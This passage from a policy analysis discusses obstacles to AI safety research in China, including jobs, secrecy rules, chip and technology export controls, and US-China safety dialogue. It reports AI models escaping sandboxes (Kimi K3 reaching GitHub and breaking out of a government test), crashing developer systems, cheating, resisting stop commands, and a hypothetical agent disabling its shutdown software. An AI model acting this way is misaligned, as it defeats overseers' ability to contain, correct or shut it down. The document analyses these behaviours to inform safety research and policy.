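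None of these surveys is good enough to establish whether the obstacle is disbelief or a lack of jobs. The student survey drew volunteers from campus forums, did not focus on people who could do technical research, and took place two years before the incidents of 2026. Respondents were also not asked whether they would take a safety job. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence surveyed a more relevant group, young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76 per cent thought "strong AI" was possible, though most did not expect it before 2050. But people can believe strong AI is possible and still consider it harmless. A survey of staff at Chinese developers would be far more useful, if companies allowed it and respondents trusted it to be anonymous.

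Even if average concern were low, there would be enough concerned people to staff a field. In the student survey, 17 per cent is about 178 people, while ByteDance's new safety department is starting with ten posts. If only one in ten of those students had the skills and the interest, they could fill those posts, and the survey covered only a small sample from two universities.

### Whether political safety crowds out the rest

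A third possibility is that the Party's definition of safety leaves little room for any other. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It cites sample test questions created partly by a body that helped draft the content-safety standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Z.ai regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet an answer from its model denied that Taiwan had undergone any democratisation.

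Sheehan and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, take the opposite view, that Chinese concerns increasingly resemble Western ones. There is good evidence for this among researchers. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua met the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in London and signed a joint statement about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, the statement warned that within a year people with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack methods that states use.

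The two sides mostly describe different people. CAICT reports that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This supports China Media Project's account of compliance teams' work. But researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Fudan, who test models for deception and self-replication, have much more in common with their Western counterparts.

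Political safety work therefore seems to crowd out frontier safety mainly by using up staff and money. Study Times and Qiushi have both printed warnings about loss of control, so the subject is not forbidden. Colville, who also wrote China Media Project's critique, suggested in October 2026 that the Party hierarchy was perhaps taking catastrophic risks more seriously.

Some risks would still be hard to study openly. In the student survey, surveillance was the most common choice for greatest worry about AI, but a researcher in Beijing would probably struggle to publish an experiment on how officials could use a leading model to watch or manipulate the public. Neither better pay nor stronger belief in the risk would remove that obstacle.

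### Telling the two explanations apart

An experiment with job advertisements could separate the effect of beliefs from that of incentives. A developer or university could randomly divide 400 final-year AI students into four groups of 100 and show them all the same frontier-safety job, with ordinary pay for two groups and 50 per cent higher pay for the other two. One group at each pay level would first read a short report on a Chinese agent that had disabled its shutdown software. The table shows invented figures for the share of each group that then applies.

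| What the students see | If a lack of good jobs is the main obstacle | If disbelief is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay, no report | 10% | 5% |
| Higher pay, no report | 30% | 8% |
| Ordinary pay, with report | 12% | 20% |
| Higher pay, with report | 33% | 25% |

The posts would have to be real, because students give up nothing by saying they would apply for a hypothetical job. The employer should also record how many applicants have job offers to train models, because applications only from people without other options would not show that strong researchers want the work.

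Professors with permanent posts provide a rougher test, because they have a secure salary and some freedom to choose their subjects. If disbelief were widespread among them, few would study severe risks. The number of university groups on Concordia's list therefore counts against disbelief as the main obstacle in universities. Some professors may have chosen a growing topic because it is easy to publish on, but that would mean they respond to incentives.

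ByteDance's recruitment will be informative if the company reveals how many people applied and where they worked before. Many applications from engineers who train models at other Chinese companies would support the explanation that safety jobs are scarce. If ByteDance filled the posts mainly from abroad, or if most of the recruits had returned to capability work two years later even though safety work offered equal pay and access to chips, disbelief in the risks would look more important.

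The evidence so far suggests that a lack of good jobs does more than beliefs to keep junior researchers out of safety work, while beliefs matter more among the people who decide whether those jobs exist. A graduate can accept an interesting safety post with good pay and enough chips without fearing extinction. But a research head who doesn't expect the danger until 2045, or who agrees with Xu that Chinese models are not yet advanced enough, has little reason to create the post. Test results from the company's own models are more likely to change that person's mind than an essay about superintelligence, especially if a trusted colleague ran the test.

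## Secrecy rules, export controls and limits on international cooperation

Chinese and American government rules affect what researchers in China can publish, which chips their employers can buy and whom they can work with abroad. Officials wrote few of these rules with safety research in mind, and the rules hinder some kinds of it much more than others.

### Reporting incidents and software flaws

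China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Colville points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal duty to tell the public either, so the public largely depends on what companies and victims choose to reveal. Hugging Face disclosed July's attack on its systems before OpenAI published its account. Colville considers voluntary disclosure by companies and victims less reliable in China. Many Chinese laboratories also have no whistleblower policy, so an engineer who thinks the company is hiding an incident has no obvious way to raise it.

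To study why agents break out of test environments, researchers need details such as the agent's task, its permissions and what it tried first. If a company in Hangzhou gives these details only to officials, a team in Beijing may make the same mistake a month later. Near misses are even harder to learn from, because a developer may not have to report an incident that harmed nobody outside the company, such as an agent crashing the developer's own servers. Chinese regulators could collect confidential reports from AI developers and publish them without names, as aviation authorities do with reports from pilots.

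For now, outsiders depend on technical papers and their own tests. Moonshot has written that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, but not that the model tends to leave its sandbox in search of answers. In August Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested K3 in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to a few websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. These testers could discover the behaviour without Moonshot's help because they had access to the model, but that access would not have revealed an incident during its training.

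The rules on software flaws restrict researchers more directly. Regulations in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model finds such a flaw in a Californian web browser, the laboratory may tell the browser's maker, but it may not send the details to the AI Security Institute to show how capable the model has become. It could tell the institute how many flaws the model had found, but the institute could not check the number.

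Z.ai published a list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down in favour of state databases. It said the list included only flaws that were already public. Colville sees the removal as a sign that the government can stop such disclosure, but cites no order from officials, so Z.ai may have just been cautious. The usual reason for secrecy, that attackers could exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it, is weak for flaws that are already public. The list let outsiders check part of Z.ai's claim to have found more than 2,400 flaws. State databases may include the same flaws, but may not show that GLM-5.3 found them.

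### Chips

American export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. A January 2026 rule allowed chips 13 times as powerful as before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The rule caps sales of each product to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. It also keeps a presumption against approving exports for data centres outside China. CFR expected the rule to block most or all exports to China if officials applied it faithfully.

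Chinese developers have spoken openly about the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, told a conference in Beijing that meeting customers' demand used up most of the team's resources. Neither was talking about safety research, but their remarks help explain why a manager might resent lending it chips that could otherwise train models or serve paying customers.

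Graylin and colleagues call the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One effect is that engineers lose time adapting models to Chinese chips. Safety teams probably lose time this way too. Software for looking inside a model may need changes before it runs on Huawei's chips, and the engineers who could rewrite it are busy with the flagship model.

Much safety research that tests finished models needs little compute, but research that changes how models are trained can need far more. Suppose a team gives an agent 34 tests, as Fangcun did, and runs each 200 times. If a run takes half an hour and a server with eight chips handles 16 runs at once, the whole evaluation uses 1,700 chip-hours. At 15 yuan per chip-hour, it would cost 25,500 yuan, or about $3,600. Xiaomi spent roughly 700 times as much, $2.6 million, on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo model. A team that wanted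 to repeat that training with one change, to see whether the agent cheated less, would have to spend most of that sum again. Using a smaller model would cost less, but it may not misbehave in the same way.

Looser chip controls might not make such retraining easier. Tech Policy Press notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve users while also training their next models, so a safety team would have to compete with both activities for any new chips.

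### Travel and access to American models

Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The authorities worried that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them. On the American side, a 2020 presidential proclamation bars entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military.

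Travel limits harm safety research more than most AI work because China has few experienced supervisors in the field. Someone starting to study deception by AI models may need to spend a month with a group in London or Berkeley, watching how its members decide whether a strange result is real. Video calls can replace some of that, and meetings in Singapore are easier for both sides.

Accusations of copying make cooperation harder still. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. American developers block accounts they suspect of this, but safety testers may also send tens of thousands of unusual questions, and developers can find it hard to tell testing from distillation. A Chinese group that loses access can no longer compare Chinese and American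 models the way the Shanghai AI Laboratory did in 2025.

The American government has also restricted access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawfare reports that the department later reversed its ban on Fable 5. Even a short ban can ruin a study that compares models over several months, and the possibility of another ban makes such a study risky to start.

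### China's export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 23 AI technologies among them in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), of which six would be banned and 17 would need a licence. The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later the scope was still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies must already register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign entity or license it for use abroad.

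The ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson warns that non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and says the rules should help keep AI under human control. But the draft also covers chip designs, computing clusters and solar panels, so protecting Chinese industry is clearly another aim.

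The proposed ban that matters most for frontier safety covers AI that writes and adapts malicious code well enough to attack infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the abilities covered include high success rates at escaping sandboxes and self-replication, both of which frontier-safety researchers try to measure. Other bans cover models trained on the state's most sensitive data, powerful agents for military or core government use, and accurate deepfake detectors for data that crosses China's borders.

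Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, its source code and key checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Safety researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when a model began to cheat. The requirement would apply to any model that passes one of three thresholds:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. In October 2026 no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as many, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
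- It has at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four such Chinese models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, number of uses or safety.

Under the last threshold, the developer of a Chinese model might need a licence to share the weights solely because the model had become one of the ten safest in the world.

The draft leaves a good deal of room for cooperation. In answers to journalists published by IT Home, the Commerce Ministry said the draft would not cover technology already public through open release or academic papers. The ministry also promised automatic licences, which officials should grant almost at once, for open release of restricted technology, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The table applies the draft to four things a safety researcher in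 China might want to do.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Let a foreign group test a restricted model over the internet | Not an export of the model, so no licence |
| Study a model whose weights are already public with a foreign group | Outside the controls |
| Send a foreign partner unpublished checkpoints of a model above a threshold | Needs a licence, which may be automatic for joint research |
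| Send a foreign partner an unpublished system that meets the malicious-code thresholds | Banned |

A paper that describes a banned technology for the first time is a harder case, because the exemption covers only what is already in the public domain and the automatic licences are for restricted technologies, not banned ones. A cautious university lawyer might tell a researcher to publish how often an agent escaped its sandbox, but not how. Leaving out the method would often make sense for safety reasons too, although it would make the experiment harder for others to repeat.

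The ban could also discourage testing, because a developer that measures how often its model escapes a sandbox produces evidence of whether the ban applies to that model. The developer can respond by not measuring, or by making the model less dangerous. Moonshot made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, announced on 24 October, less dangerous by removing cyber-related data from its training. The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

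Moonshot could hardly have filtered the data and trained the model in the eight days after the draft appeared, but it may have known what was coming. etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), citing a state media account, reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. RANE describes meetings in which officials also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak Chinese companies' model technology. If they do so without defining a leak narrowly, researchers may stop discussing an unreleased model's faults even with friends at other companies.

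So far the registration duty does not seem to have stopped open release. The state media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. Concordia AI (2026) headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". But according to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They do not say whether the draft was the reason. If other developers did the same, foreign researchers could still query Chinese models over the internet but could no longer examine their internal workings or retrain them.

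### The channels that remain

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. It launched in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris, and its listed address is at Tsinghua. Unlike the British and American institutes, it mainly represents its country abroad instead of testing models. Singer and colleagues found that it gave China a way to discuss frontier risks outside the United Nations, which is the government's usual choice for such talks.

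A foreign institute can still use the association to reach people who test models, because the association's members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. But the association can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model. Singer and colleagues' findings date from June 2025, so the association may have taken on more work since then.

Scientists also cooperate through their own channels. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore and produced the Singapore Consensus, which lists research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. It is not binding and provides no funding, but a Chinese professor could cite it in a grant application to show that safety research is respectable abroad.

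The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and which safeguards work. Chinese experts have contributed to it, and Chinese policy advisers read it. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank, cited the report in May 2026 when arguing that AI risks had become a global issue. The report helps researchers agree on what they know, but it does not provide a joint laboratory for them to work in.

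China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes its aim as closing the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. China's Commerce Ministry has promised the organisation's members easier access to controlled Chinese technology for training, sharing technology and making rules together. That could spread Chinese safety tests to countries that have none, but it will do little to connect Chinese researchers with the most experienced groups in America.

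The most closely watched channel is between the two governments, which held talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that people must keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated disputes. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to try again.

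The agreement became more definite at their September summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side, and they are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where China's State Council uses "AI". In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese statement said it would take place in November.

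In a speech reported on 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange on testing would be the most useful part of the dialogue for safety research if it includes people who run tests. Diplomats can agree that agents should obey a stop command, but they are unlikely to know why one agent obeyed in 98 per cent of runs and another in 61 per cent.

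In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to share through the channel. China is arguably closer to the first step because it already requires cybersecurity incidents to be reported. Even if the channel worked, it might not help researchers, since both governments would probably keep the reports confidential.

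### Whether foreigners should help

Some American security analysts, including some at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, see Chinese AI itself as the threat. On this view, making Chinese models more dependable also makes them more useful to China's armed forces and to hackers. An American who helps a Chinese laboratory stop its agents from cheating cannot control who uses the improved agents, especially if the laboratory releases the weights. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

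Those attacks are also a reason to want more safety research in China. DeepSeek will keep building models whether or not foreigners talk to its researchers, and better tests before release might have shown how much the model could help an attacker. The security argument is weaker against sharing tests for dangerous abilities than against sharing training methods, because sharing a test would probably help a Chinese developer discover a danger sooner.

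In a separate dispute over chips, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have objected to trading them for promises about safety. The best reason for their objection is that a developer could quietly abandon its promise after the United States had delivered the chips and could no longer take them back. Outsiders would struggle to notice because so few Chinese companies publish safety results. Chips that Washington supplied for safety experiments would also work just as well for training the next model.

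In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on safety, and argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on export controls will change its calculations. But this pressure hinders safety research by making experiments that need retraining harder to run. It also supports a complaint Kimmel found in Chinese state media, that the United States confuses AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A Chinese researcher who proposes working with Americans then has to answer that complaint as well as the usual questions about cost.

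A foreign university could avoid some of the difficulty by lending computing time instead of selling chips. It could run an agreed safety experiment on its own machines and stop if the Chinese partner broke the terms. But the partner might need a Chinese export licence to send an unreleased model abroad, and the university would have to satisfy American export controls. These rules would make the experiment slow to arrange even if both governments approved of it in principle. Using an open-weight model would avoid the need for the Chinese licence.

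Narrow technical exchange has supporters in both countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic, and suggests technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and shared definitions of risks. Such exchanges require little trust between the two sides. If an American institute sends CAICT a test of whether models resist being shut down, CAICT can run it on Chinese models and see for itself whether the test works.

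Sceptics can reasonably object that narrow exchanges may produce little more than meetings. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also warns that China would not accept a passive role in safety frameworks that the United States defined alone. Exchanges would therefore have to go both ways, with American testers trying Chinese methods such as Fudan's AutoControl Arena.

Kimi K3 would be a good model to start with. The British and American institutes have already tested its cyber abilities, and its weights are public, so the Chinese draft would not require a licence to study it. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the same tests on it, and the two sides could then compare scores and work out why they differed, without exchanging chips, unpublished flaws or secret models. Chinese testers would also get some practice working with experienced colleagues, which travel limits now make difficult.
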